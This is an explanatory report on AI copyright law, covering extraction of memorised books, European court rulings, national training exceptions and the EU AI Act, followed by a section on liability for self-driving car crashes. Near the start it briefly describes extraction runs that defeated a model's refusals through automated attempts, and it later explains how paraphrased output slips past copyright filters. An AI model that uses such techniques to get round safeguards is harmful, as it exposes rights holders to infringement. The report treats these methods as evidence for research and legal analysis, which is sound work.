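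In extraction tests, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 76.8 per cent of the first *Harry Potter* book and xAI's Grok 3 reproduced 70.3 per cent, with no refusals to get around. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 95.8 per cent, but only after automated attempts to defeat its safeguards. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 needed about twenty times as many attempts and stopped after the first chapter, at 4.0 per cent. These figures come from the best single runs, and settings differed between systems, so they do not rank the companies fairly. For most of the other copyrighted books, the models reproduced 10 per cent or less. Developers have since released newer models.

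The Claude run cost about $120, far more than a paperback, while the Gemini run cost $2.44 but left out almost a quarter of the book. Neither looks like a serious threat to sales of *Harry Potter*. The results are more useful to an author who needs to prove that a company copied her book, or to rebut the company's claim that its model contains only general patterns.

The figures were higher in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), which studied fine-tuning, meaning further training of a finished model on a smaller set of texts. It tested three commercial models on 81 books and reported that they could reproduce up to 85 to 90 per cent of some of the books. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, objects that the study counted any match of five words or more, which could include a phrase as ordinary as "two cups on the table",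 and pooled the matches over 100 attempts for each excerpt. For a typical book, that meant searching about 100 times as much generated text as the book contained. The prompts also contained detailed summaries of the passages, which might have given away some of the wording.

Cooper's objection is sound, although he helped to develop rival measurements and so isn't neutral. Without running the same test on books the models had never seen, nobody can tell how much of the 85 to 90 per cent is coincidence. He accepts that the longest matches, which ran to hundreds of consecutive words, were real extraction. Current and prospective plaintiffs have asked him about the study, and they would do better to rely on those long passages than on the percentage.

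### Is the model itself a copy?

If a model's weights contain a copy of a book, the developer may infringe copyright by making the model, and anyone who downloads the weights makes another copy, even if no user ever asks for the book. In November 2025, two European courts considered versions of the question of whether weights contain copies, within a week of each other.

GEMA, a society that collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI in Munich over the lyrics of nine German songs. The regional court held on 11 November that both the lyrics memorised in the models and those in ChatGPT's answers infringed copyright, according to RTÉ's *German music body wins copyright case against OpenAI*. The court relied partly on the very high probabilities of the memorised tokens, often close to 100 per cent, according to Mondaq. The court considered it irrelevant that the lyrics were spread across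 the weights as numbers, since users could retrieve them with simple prompts. It also refused to apply the EU's exception for text and data mining.

The Munich court ordered OpenAI to stop and to disclose information, and left damages for later, according to TechnoLlama, a copyright blog whose author found parts of the court's reasoning unconvincing. Compliance could be difficult because a developer can't simply delete a song from the weights. Conventus Law suggests that compliance may require filters, licences or retraining future versions. MME (2026) reports that OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, and Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending before the Munich Higher Regional Court. There appears to be no appeal ruling yet.

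The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over its image generator, Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its copyright claim about outputs, and also its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*. Getty still claimed that Stability had imported an "infringing copy" by distributing the model in the UK. On 4 November Justice Joanna Smith rejected this claim because the model "does not store or reproduce any copyright works", as quoted in Engadget's *UK High Court sides with Stability AI over Getty in copyright case*.

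Getty says that making the model weights would have infringed its copyright if Stability had done so in the UK (Adde, 2026, *Getty Images v Stability AI*). On appeal, it argues that this is enough to make the weights an "infringing copy", even if they contain no actual copy of its photographs (Tobitt, 2025). The trial judge gave Getty permission to appeal because the argument had "a real prospect of success" (UK High Court, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*). The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in the week of 9 November 2026 (Pinsent Masons, *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*) and does not appear to have given judgment.

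These two rulings conflict less than their results suggest. GEMA could show that ChatGPT output lyrics, while the London judge proceeded on the basis that Stable Diffusion stored no images. Her finding does not necessarily extend to all image models, since Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted about a hundred training images from an early version of Stable Diffusion in 2023.

US courts have rejected the claim that a model is automatically an infringing adaptation of everything in its training data, but they have not decided whether a model contains a copy of a work it has memorised. In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) expect judges to take a practical approach and find a copy only if the work is straightforward to extract. Under that approach, Llama 3.1 70B would probably contain a copy of *Harry Potter* but not of *Sandman Slim*. Lemley has represented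 AI companies, including Meta and Anthropic, though the prediction does not always favour them.

Such a finding would be most serious for companies that publish their weights, since a court could order them to stop distributing the model. Statutory damages would not multiply with downloads, because US law sets one award per work, however many copies the company distributes. Rowling could get at most $150,000 in statutory damages for one book, even if Llama were downloaded a million times. A developer could still argue that the copy inside the model is fair use, particularly if the developer keeps the weights private and the system never outputs the text.

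### Recognisable characters

The film studios have sued mainly over the images and videos that the models produce. Disney and Universal sued the image generator Midjourney in June 2025 over pictures of characters such as Darth Vader and Shrek. Warner Bros. Discovery separately sued Midjourney that September, and all three studios together sued MiniMax, the Chinese developer of the video generator Hailuo. No court appears to have decided yet whether the outputs infringe.

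US copyright protects a sufficiently distinctive character as well as the film it appears in. In *DC Comics v. Towle* (2015), the Ninth Circuit held that a man had infringed copyright by building and selling replicas of the Batmobile, because the car counted as a character. The studios therefore don't have to match an output to a frame of film or measure what the model has memorised. A new picture of Shrek eating noodles could infringe even though no film shows him doing so. However, some pictures would be parody or comment, and a court might find those to be fair use.

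### Who made the infringing copy?

Midjourney and similar companies can reply that the user made the picture. In *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), the Second Circuit held that customers, not their cable company, made the copies when they recorded programmes on the company's remote machines. But in *American Broadcasting Companies v. Aereo* (2014), the Supreme Court held that a service streaming broadcast television was itself performing the programmes, even though subscribers chose what to watch.

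The comparison with a recorder fits generative AI poorly. A cable customer chooses the programme that the recorder copies, but someone who asks an image generator for "a friendly green ogre" may receive Shrek without meaning to copy anyone. In that case, the system supplied the protected features. If the user instead spends hours wording requests to defeat the safeguards, the user looks much more like the infringer. Cooper and colleagues would draw roughly this line, holding developers more responsible when simple prompts produce infringing text.

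The European rulings are similar. The Munich court held OpenAI, not its users, responsible for the lyrics. In London, according to Mondaq, Getty won a limited trade mark claim because some images carried its watermark, and the judge blamed Stability, which controlled the training data, rather than the person who typed the prompt. Even if a US court treats the user as the direct infringer, a company that encourages infringement can also be liable, as the Supreme Court held in 2005 in a case about the file-sharing company Grokster.

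### What filters can do

A filter may block a request, or it may compare an answer with a collection of protected works and block the answer if the match is too long. Filters helped Anthropic in *Bartz*, where Alsup noted that software between the model and its users kept infringing text from reaching them. A company can also cite its filters as evidence that it did not encourage copying.

The limits of output filters depend on the kind of work. Software can find a 50-word match with a novel fairly easily, but an answer that changes every tenth word may get past a search for exact matches. Blocking the word "Shrek" doesn't block a request for a green ogre with trumpet-shaped ears. A stricter filter would also stop a critic from quoting a paragraph or a parent from making a harmless birthday card.

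A filter does not remove memorised works from the model's weights, so it would not fully address the Munich court's ruling. And when a developer publishes the weights, anyone who downloads them can run the model without the filter. Developers can reduce memorisation earlier, for example by removing duplicates of a work from the training data, but famous passages appear on so many websites that some duplicates will probably remain.

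### Fetching live pages

A chatbot can also reproduce a work that its model has never memorised. When a user asks about recent news, many systems search the web, copy the relevant pages and give the text to the model. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, asked Judge Stein in October 2026 for permission to file a brief supporting neither side in the OpenAI case. According to Rijo, it argued that training was probably fair use but fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably was not.

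The distinction makes sense because a reader who gets most of an article from a chatbot has little reason to open the original. But if the health chatbot answers a question about a drug recall with only the drug's name, the reason for the recall and a link to the news report, it has mostly used unprotected facts.

Detailed summaries are the hard cases. In November 2025 a federal judge in New York refused to dismiss news publishers' claims that summaries by the AI company Cohere copied too much of their articles' expression. In a case brought by a Hungarian publisher, an adviser to the EU's highest court has suggested that Google could be liable when Gemini's answers infringe copyright, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. The opinion doesn't bind the court.

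Copying through retrieval is easier to fix than copying through memorisation, because the company chooses which pages to fetch and how much of them to show. It can shorten its quotations or skip a publisher's site without retraining the model. This control also makes it harder for the company to argue that the copying was accidental.

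## What does copyright law outside the United States allow?

Japan and Singapore let a company train a model on most copyrighted works without permission or payment. The European Union does too, unless the owner has opted out. The United Kingdom has an exception only for non-commercial research. An Indian committee has proposed that owners be paid but have no right to refuse. China has no exception specifically for training, though one of its courts has suggested that training may be lawful. The law of the country where a model is trained usually governs the copying, and developers can choose that country. Governments therefore also disagree about whether they can set conditions for models trained elsewhere.

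### Europe's exception and its opt-out

The EU's 2019 copyright directive has two exceptions for text and data mining, which it defines as "any automated analytical technique aimed at analysing text and data in digital form" to generate information such as patterns and trends. Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, such as universities and museums, copy works for scientific research if they have lawful access to them, and copyright owners can't opt out. Article 4 lets anyone, including a commercial developer, copy lawfully accessible works for any kind of mining unless the owners have reserved their rights. For works published online, the reservation should be machine-readable.

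Critics of applying Article 4 to generative AI say that legislators in 2019 were thinking of statistical analysis, not of systems that write competing articles. The wording favours developers, since training consists largely of finding patterns in text. EU courts have consistently treated training as text and data mining, according to Open Future's *LAION Round 2* (2025). However, the Munich court in the GEMA case held that the exception did not cover song lyrics memorised in the model.

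An opt-out has practical limits even when a developer respects it. An author who opts out in 2026 does not remove her work from a model trained in 2024. Copyright owners also usually opt out through a website's settings, so a novelist whose chapter has been copied to somebody else's site can only ask for its removal.

### What a machine can read

The leading case on opt-outs concerns LAION, a German non-profit that published a dataset of more than 5.85 billion image-text pairs for training AI models, according to Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V*. LAION downloaded each picture so that software could check whether the text described it. One picture, by photographer Robert Kneschke, came from a stock photo agency. Bird & Bird's *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted (Kneschke v. LAION)* explains that an ordinary sentence in the agency's terms prohibited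 "automated programs" from downloading its pictures, and that Kneschke argued this was a valid opt-out.

Kneschke lost his case against LAION in Hamburg's regional court in September 2024. The judges nevertheless suggested that an opt-out written as an ordinary sentence might be machine-readable, because language models can now understand one. IPWatchdog's *German Court Says Non-Commercial AI Training Data Meets Scientific Research Exception* (2024) points out a gap in that reasoning, since LAION had downloaded the picture in 2021. Freshfields reports that the higher regional court dismissed Kneschke's appeal on 10 December 2025 and held that the opt-out was not machine-readable. The court also held that LAION qualified for the research exception, so Kneschke would have lost even if the opt-out had been machine-readable. His case is now pending at Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

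A commercial developer can't rely on LAION's status as a research organisation. The dataset contains links rather than pictures, so a company that trains on it has to download the pictures itself and check for opt-outs under Article 4.

In a 2024 Amsterdam case, the opt-out was defective for a different reason. The publisher DPG Media had used robots.txt to disallow several AI crawlers by name, but not that of the news-monitoring company it later sued, so the court held that it had not opted out against that company. An owner who lists crawlers by name therefore hasn't opted out against those it doesn't know about.

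### The first generative AI case at the EU's highest court

The Hungarian publisher Like Company sued Google over its Gemini chatbot, and the case reached the EU's Court of Justice in April 2025. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, an adviser to the court, gave his opinion on 3 November 2026. The court often follows such opinions but doesn't have to. Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs* lists the case as still under deliberation.

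Szpunar considered the questions about training hypothetical, partly because nothing showed that Google had trained on the publisher's articles. He answered them anyway, and thinks Article 4 generally permits training (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). According to William Fry, the publisher had argued that the exception did not apply because the training caused economic harm and was not scientific research. The research argument is weak, since only Article 3 is limited to research. The economic harm argument is more serious, because international treaties allow copyright exceptions only in special cases that don't conflict with the normal exploitation of a work or unreasonably prejudice its owner. Szpunar concluded that this test did not require a narrower reading of the exception, but he warns in *Like Company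 v Google Ireland Limited* (2026) that some of his views on the hypothetical questions are provisional.

*EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Szpunar would bar developers from collecting training works from obviously illegal sources, such as pirate libraries, and from getting around technical barriers. He accepts opt-outs made through robots.txt or Google-Extended, a setting with which a website can refuse to let Google use its pages for Gemini. He would even accept a sentence in the terms of use if current crawlers can reliably understand it. The kind of sentence that failed as an opt-out from LAION's 2021 download might therefore be valid against a crawler in 2026.

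Most of the opinion's practical importance lies in what it proposes for chatbots that fetch live pages. Like Company does not claim copyright in its articles. It relies on a separate right that the 2019 directive gives press publishers over online uses of their publications. Szpunar says this right protects the way an article is expressed and not the news in it. A chatbot could infringe it in either of two ways:

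- it reaches the article unlawfully, for example by getting around a paywall
- its answer recognisably reuses the article's expression, to the point that the reader no longer needs the original

The provider would be responsible if such uses were inherent in its business model, or if it had not taken credible and effective measures against them.

The publisher's example probably fails this test. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) describes an article about a singer who wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to Lake Balaton. When asked to summarise it, Gemini described a pool 25 metres long, 15 wide and 5 deep, none of which was in the article. An answer with invented contents borrows little of the article's expression, so an inaccurate summary can be less likely to infringe this right than an accurate one.

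Google also argued that publishers who put articles online for free implicitly let chatbots reuse them, and Szpunar rejected this. In *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* (2026), the competition scholar Thibault Schrepel counts 34 assumptions about the market in Szpunar's opinion, 18 of them without a source. Schrepel says no competition authority has found that publishers can bargain with companies like Google, which is the opinion's central assumption. This is a weakness, because a right to refuse does little for a small news site that depends on Google for most of its readers and fears losing them.

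### The AI Act's copyright duties

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act adds two copyright duties for companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe, including open-source models. They must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, particularly for finding and respecting opt-outs. They must also publish a summary of the content they used for training.

Under the European Commission's template for the summary, issued in July 2025, developers list their main datasets and the web domains from which they took the most material. A large company must list the top 10 per cent of domains. The summary does not list individual works. A newspaper could learn that a developer had scraped its site, but a novelist whose book was in a collection of millions would probably learn only that the developer had used the collection. Szpunar mentions the summary as a way for copyright owners to check whether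 developers respect their opt-outs, though it gives them a starting point and little proof.

A voluntary code of practice spells out the policy in more detail. Companies that sign its copyright chapter promise to follow robots.txt, avoid pirate sites, take steps against infringing outputs and give copyright owners a way to complain. Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety. Both companies must still comply with the Act, but they have to show their compliance in some other way.

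Both duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to bring older ones into compliance. The Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It does not appear to have fined anyone over them yet. An author who wants compensation still has to sue under copyright law.

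### Japan and Singapore

Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act, in force since 2019, lets anyone use a work in any necessary way if the purpose is not to enjoy the thoughts or feelings it expresses. The statute lists data analysis as an example of such a use. A company that copies a million novels to train a model therefore normally needs no permission, even if it sells the model. The article gives copyright owners no general right to opt out.

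Japan's exception has two important limits, which the country's Agency for Cultural Affairs explained in guidance in 2024. First, a developer loses the exception if it also intends to reproduce the works' expression. Someone who fine-tunes an image generator on one illustrator's drawings to produce recognisable parts of them would need permission, while someone who wants only her general style might not, because copyright doesn't protect style.

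Second, the exception does not cover uses that would unreasonably harm the owner's interests. The agency's standard example is a company that copies, without paying, a database that its owner sells for data analysis. The agency would extend this to some websites that block AI crawlers, if the circumstances suggest that the owner plans to sell the content as a database. A block can therefore be evidence of a market in Japan, but it doesn't by itself prohibit copying. The guidance doesn't bind Japanese courts, which appear not to have ruled on how far this limit goes.

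Three Japanese newspapers, the *Yomiuri*, *Nikkei* and *Asahi*, sued the AI search company Perplexity in Tokyo in August 2025. Their suits concern articles that Perplexity fetched to answer users' questions. Article 30-4 is a weaker defence for this use because the user reads the result. The court does not appear to have ruled yet.

Singapore's Copyright Act 2021 has an exception for "computational data analysis", which expressly includes using works as examples to improve a computer program. It applies to commercial developers, and a contract can't exclude it. If a developer subscribes to a news archive whose terms forbid data analysis, that ban is void. But the developer needs lawful access, so it can't bypass the archive's paywall. It also generally can't use copies it knows are pirated, or share the copies it makes, except with people who are verifying its results or working with it on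 the same research.

A company that publishes its model's weights could break that last condition, because releasing weights that contain a copy of a book might count as sharing the copy. Singapore's courts do not appear to have considered the question.

### The United Kingdom's unfinished reform

British law permits text and data mining only for non-commercial research, so a company that trains a commercial model in Britain on unlicensed works takes a serious risk. Getty's abandoned training claim against Stability AI suggests that companies can largely avoid this risk by training abroad.

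In December 2024 the UK government proposed an exception with an opt-out, much like the EU's. The proposal received about 11,500 responses. Among those who used the online survey, 88 per cent wanted to require licences in all cases and only 3 per cent backed the government's preferred option. Respondents were self-selected, and many authors and musicians had campaigned for responses, so the figures measure the strength of the opposition better than they measure public opinion.

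Parliament then required the government to publish an economic assessment and a report on copyright and AI. Both appeared in March 2026. The government said it no longer preferred the opt-out model and would gather more evidence before changing the law. It does not appear to have proposed a replacement since. For now, the old research exception still applies, and the law on models trained abroad remains uncertain.

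### India's compulsory licence

In December 2025, a committee appointed by India's commerce ministry suggested giving developers an automatic licence to train on any work they had lawfully accessed. Copyright owners could not refuse. Developers would pay a share of their revenue once they started making money from the model. A government-appointed body would set the rate, and a single collecting organisation would distribute the payments. The committee thought an opt-out would do little for small creators, who can't monitor what developers copy, and that individual licences would be too costly for start-ups.

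Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's trade association, dissented and asked for an exception with an opt-out. Developers object that they would pay a share of revenue that may have little to do with Indian works. At a hypothetical rate of 0.5 per cent, a company that earned $10 billion worldwide from its models would owe $50 million, whether Indian works made up a tenth of its training data or a thousandth.

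Authors have the opposite complaint, that they could not keep their books out of a model or hold out for a better price. If the $50 million were shared equally among five million works, they would get $10 for each book. Paying more for valuable works would be fairer, but it would require measuring how much each work contributed to a model, which nobody can yet do reliably.

The proposal does not appear to have become law. Brazil's Senate passed a bill in December 2024 that would also make developers pay for training, but would let copyright owners refuse. The bill appears to still be awaiting final approval.

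The EU might find an Indian-style licence hard to adopt. Szpunar gave another opinion on 19 November 2026, about a Belgian law on online platforms' payments to publishers and artists. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation* (2026), he thinks a country may supervise negotiations between publishers and platforms, but publishers must remain free to refuse permission or give it for free. The case doesn't concern AI training, but a licence that publishers can't refuse would conflict with his reasoning.

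### China

China's copyright statute has no exception for text and data mining. The country's 2023 rules on generative AI services require providers to use data from lawful sources and not to infringe intellectual property, but they don't address whether unlicensed training is an infringement.

Two cases about the Japanese superhero Ultraman give some guidance. In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court held a company liable because the image generator on its website produced pictures of the character. The court awarded 10,000 yuan, roughly $1,400, and told the company to prevent such outputs. It refused to order the removal of Ultraman from the training data because the company had not trained the model, which belonged to another firm.

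In the second case, users of a platform in Hangzhou uploaded pictures of Ultraman to train small add-on models, which other users could use to generate images of him. The courts held the platform liable for assisting the infringement. They were more lenient about training in general, suggesting that it may be lawful if the developer doesn't aim to reproduce the original expression and doesn't unreasonably harm the copyright owner. Chinese courts don't have to follow these decisions, and neither case directly addressed the liability of a developer that had trained a large model on unlicensed works.

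### Training in Tokyo, selling in Paris

Suppose a company copies ten million web pages onto servers in Tokyo and trains a model there. A million of the pages come from French newspapers that have opted out through robots.txt. The company then sells the model to customers in Paris.

| Act | Law that probably applies | What is disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the pages and training in Tokyo | Japanese copyright law | Whether the AI Act also requires the company to respect the French opt-outs |
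| Installing the weights on a server in Paris | French copyright law | Whether the weights contain copies of the articles |
| Answering a customer in Paris | French copyright law and the press publishers' right | Whether the answer reuses an article's expression |
| Offering the model in the EU | The AI Act | How far its copyright duties reach back to the training |

The newspapers could sue in Japan over the training, because the Berne Convention, an international treaty, gives foreign authors the same protection there as Japanese ones. They would have to show that the copying fell outside Article 30-4, and their opt-outs alone would not show this. French copyright law would not normally cover copies the company made only in Tokyo.

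If the company keeps the weights in Tokyo and lets French customers use the model over the internet, it also avoids the dispute in the second row, but French law would still apply to the model's answers.

Under a recital of the EU's AI Act, a developer selling a model in the EU should comply with the Act's copyright duty wherever it trained the model, so that nobody gains an advantage from weaker rules abroad. João Pedro Quintais, a copyright scholar, thinks this conflicts with the basic principle that an act such as training is governed by the copyright law of the place where it happens, which he explains in *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality* (2025). In an interview for MLex's *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality* (2025), he said that a model trained abroad would not need to comply with the EU's opt-out rules, although the AI Act makes respect for copyright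 a practical condition of entering the market.

The company could therefore argue that it has a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and that this law doesn't cover copying in Tokyo. A recital can help a court interpret an article but can't create a duty alone. The Commission could answer that Article 53 specifically mentions opt-outs, and that this provision would achieve very little if developers could avoid it by renting servers in another country. It could add that the Act only sets a condition for selling in Europe, as the EU does for many imported goods, and doesn't forbid anything in Japan.

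The Commission's argument seems somewhat stronger on the law's purpose, and the company's on its text. No court appears to have ruled on the question. Even if the Commission is right, the newspapers would benefit only indirectly. The Commission could fine the company or restrict the model's sale, but the training would still be lawful in Japan, and the newspapers would have no French copyright claim over it.

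## How has liability shaped the deployment of self-driving cars?

Courts, regulators and insurers have dealt with self-driving cars for longer than with chatbots. No damages award appears to have driven a major company off American roads so far. Uber and Cruise each lost far more when regulators stopped their cars from operating after a serious crash than they did from damages. Liability has more subtly affected how much of the driving companies are willing to take responsibility for.

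### Who is driving?

SAE International, an engineers' association, sorts driving systems into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 2, called driver assistance, the car steers and controls its speed, but a person must watch the road and remains responsible for the driving. Tesla's Autopilot was a Level 2 system. At Level 3, the car drives itself in limited conditions, such as slow motorway traffic, and the person may look away until the car signals them to take over. At Level 4, nobody has to take over within the area and conditions the car was built for. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, runs Level 4 taxis with nobody in the driver's seat.

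After a Level 2 crash, the carmaker can blame a driver who should have been watching. It loses that defence at Level 4, so it has a reason to sell even a very capable system as mere assistance. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and expert witness against Tesla, made this point in a podcast. She called drivers the company's scapegoat and said it will lose that scapegoat when a car really drives itself, according to a transcript attached to a court motion by Tesla (2025).

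### The Uber death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to intervene if necessary.

The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates serious transport accidents, found that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. But the software kept reclassifying her, for example from a vehicle to a bicycle, and each time it discarded her earlier positions, which it needed to predict her path. Uber's engineers had not allowed for pedestrians outside a crossing. When the software recognised an emergency, 1.2 seconds before the impact, it waited a second before acting, a delay Uber had built in to avoid braking for false alarms. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted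 emergency braking while its own software drove.

Vasquez had been streaming a television show on her phone. The Board named her inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety procedures and weak supervision of its safety drivers as contributing causes. In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor decided there was no basis for charging Uber. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide, pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years' probation.

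Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks, so no jury considered whether the software was defective. Arizona's governor suspended the company's tests. Uber sold its self-driving unit in December 2020, though the unit's heavy losses were another reason to sell.

The criminal penalty therefore fell on the person with the least control over the design. People who monitor a machine that is nearly always right tend to stop paying attention, and Uber had earlier cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. Vasquez could still have put her phone away, but a company has little reason to make monitoring easier if it can always blame the person doing it.

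### Cruise and the missing part of the story

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked hard but hit her. It then wrongly registered a side collision and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

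Cruise could reasonably defend the impact, because the human driver who fled had caused it and few drivers could have stopped in time. The dragging was much harder to defend, because a careful driver would probably have realised that someone was under the car. Cruise reportedly paid the woman between $8 million and $12 million.

Cruise's account of the crash did more damage. Its staff showed regulators a video but didn't mention the dragging, and a poor internet connection interrupted the video in some of the meetings. On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, finding that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented their safety. Cruise then stopped driverless operations nationwide. It later paid $1.5 million to the federal road safety regulator and $500,000 to settle a criminal case in which it admitted filing a false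 report. California's utilities commission also fined it $112,500.

If the reported settlement figure is right, the crash cost Cruise at most about $14 million in compensation and penalties. General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on the business when it stopped funding the taxis in December 2024, blaming the cost of expansion and growing competition. Those were real problems, but by then Cruise had carried almost no passengers for a year and had lost the trust of its regulators.

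### The Tesla crash on Card Sound Road

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his 2019 Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot limited the car to 45 miles per hour on that road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. Benavides Leon died, and Angulo was severely injured.

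McGee settled with the plaintiffs, who continued their suit against Tesla. In June 2025, Judge Beth Bloom sent the central claims to trial. Her order, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), describes facts that helped each side.

McGee admitted that watching the road was his job and that he would have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away if he had been looking. About a minute before the crash, the display had shown him a message that the cruise control would not brake while he pressed the accelerator. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that he might have reached for his phone even without Autopilot.

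However, the car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, and it neither braked nor sounded an alert. According to Tesla's manual, Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, was for limited-access highways, but the company let drivers use it on roads like this one. The car had also locked McGee out of Autopilot 23 times in three months for inattention. After a lockout, he often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and switched Autopilot on again.

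According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed in support of Tesla, the plaintiffs alleged that the car was defective because it lacked three things:

- geofencing, which would have used the car's location to disable Autopilot on unsuitable roads
- a camera to check that the driver was watching the road
- automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane

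The braking claim looks the weakest. Tesla argued that no car in 2019 would have stopped while its driver was pressing the accelerator, and its expert had tested other advanced cars from that year. The Chamber adds that braking for objects outside the lane would have caused more false alarms and perhaps rear-end collisions.

The plaintiffs had a better case on geofencing and monitoring. They said that General Motors already limited its rival system to suitable roads, and that the National Transportation Safety Board had recommended such limits in 2017. The lockouts also gave Tesla evidence that McGee was misusing the system. Tesla answered that no car had all the features the plaintiffs wanted and that drivers had crashed at the same junction without Autopilot. Bloom held that a crash can have several legal causes, and that jurors could find that Autopilot's design had encouraged McGee to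 rely on it too much.

Tesla had usually avoided this result. Many similar suits were dismissed or settled (Fortune, 2025), but Tesla turned down an offer to settle this one for $60 million. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that Tesla won the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, in which the driver had been drinking. In this case, the victims were bystanders. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* notes that in most states a driver who was 67 per cent at fault would have recovered nothing.

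### How $129 million became $243 million

In August 2025, the jury valued the plaintiffs' losses at $129 million, with $59 million for Benavides's death and $70 million for Angulo's injuries. It put 67 per cent of the fault on McGee and 33 per cent on Tesla. Florida generally makes each defendant pay only its own share, so Tesla owed $42.57 million of the $129 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing Tesla's total to $242.57 million.

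Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, Insurance Journal (2026) reported. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending, and there appears to be no ruling yet. The court could leave Tesla owing very different amounts:

| Possible result | Compensation | Punitive damages | Total |
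|---|---|---|---|
| The judgment stands | $42.57 million | $200 million | $242.57 million |
| Punitive damages limited to three times Tesla's share | $42.57 million | $127.71 million | $170.28 million |
| Punitive damages limited to Tesla's share | $42.57 million | $42.57 million | $85.14 million |
| No punitive damages | $42.57 million | None | $42.57 million |
| Tesla not liable | None | None | None |

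The second row depends on a Florida statute that generally limits punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages awarded. If the compensatory damages are the whole $129 million, the limit is $387 million and the punitive award is well below it. Tesla argues that only the $42.57 million it must itself pay should count, because otherwise a defendant 1 per cent at fault for a $300,000 loss would owe $3,000 in compensation but could face $900,000 in punitive damages. Tesla also cites a 2023 Florida Supreme Court decision that compared a punitive award with the reduced compensatory figure. This seems one of its better arguments, though the court didn't expressly decide what the statute means. According to Michigan Public (2025), Tesla says a pre-trial agreement will reduce what it pays in any case.

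Tesla's request to eliminate the punitive damages is more ambitious. Florida requires clear and convincing proof of extreme misconduct, and in *Tesla v. Banner* (2025) a Florida appeals court refused to allow punitive damages over another fatal Autopilot crash. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that nothing Tesla did deserves punishment.

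The plaintiffs' side recovered crash data that Tesla had told them did not exist, and Bloom sanctioned the company in October 2025 for "willful" violations, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Tesla has called its failure to produce the data a mistake. The sanction makes the company less sympathetic, but the data dispute could still help it on appeal. Bloom had told the plaintiffs that the data was irrelevant to punitive damages, while Cummings said in the podcast that jurors had awarded those damages because of a cover-up. Cummings wasn't in the jury room, but Tesla can argue that jurors punished it for its conduct after the crash.

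The Chamber also warns that the verdict will lead manufacturers to abandon new safety features. That prediction is more convincing for emergency braking than for the rest of the case. A carmaker worried about geofencing claims can restrict where its system works, as General Motors had done, and still sell it.

Florida's legislature considered limiting such suits, but the bill died in committee in March 2026, Electrek reports. Tesla has also had some success against buyers who say it exaggerated what its cars could do. The Ninth Circuit decertified their class action because they couldn't show that every member of the class had seen the same statement, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*. The buyers have asked the full court to reconsider, Law360 reports in *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*.

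In December 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted a judge's finding that the name "Autopilot" misled buyers, and it threatened to suspend Tesla's sales licence for 30 days. Tesla stopped using the name in its California marketing within about two months.

### Who pays first?

Suppose a car driving itself brakes too late and breaks a cyclist's leg. Her medical bills and lost earnings come to 80,000 dollars, euros or pounds. Neither she nor anyone in the car did anything wrong.

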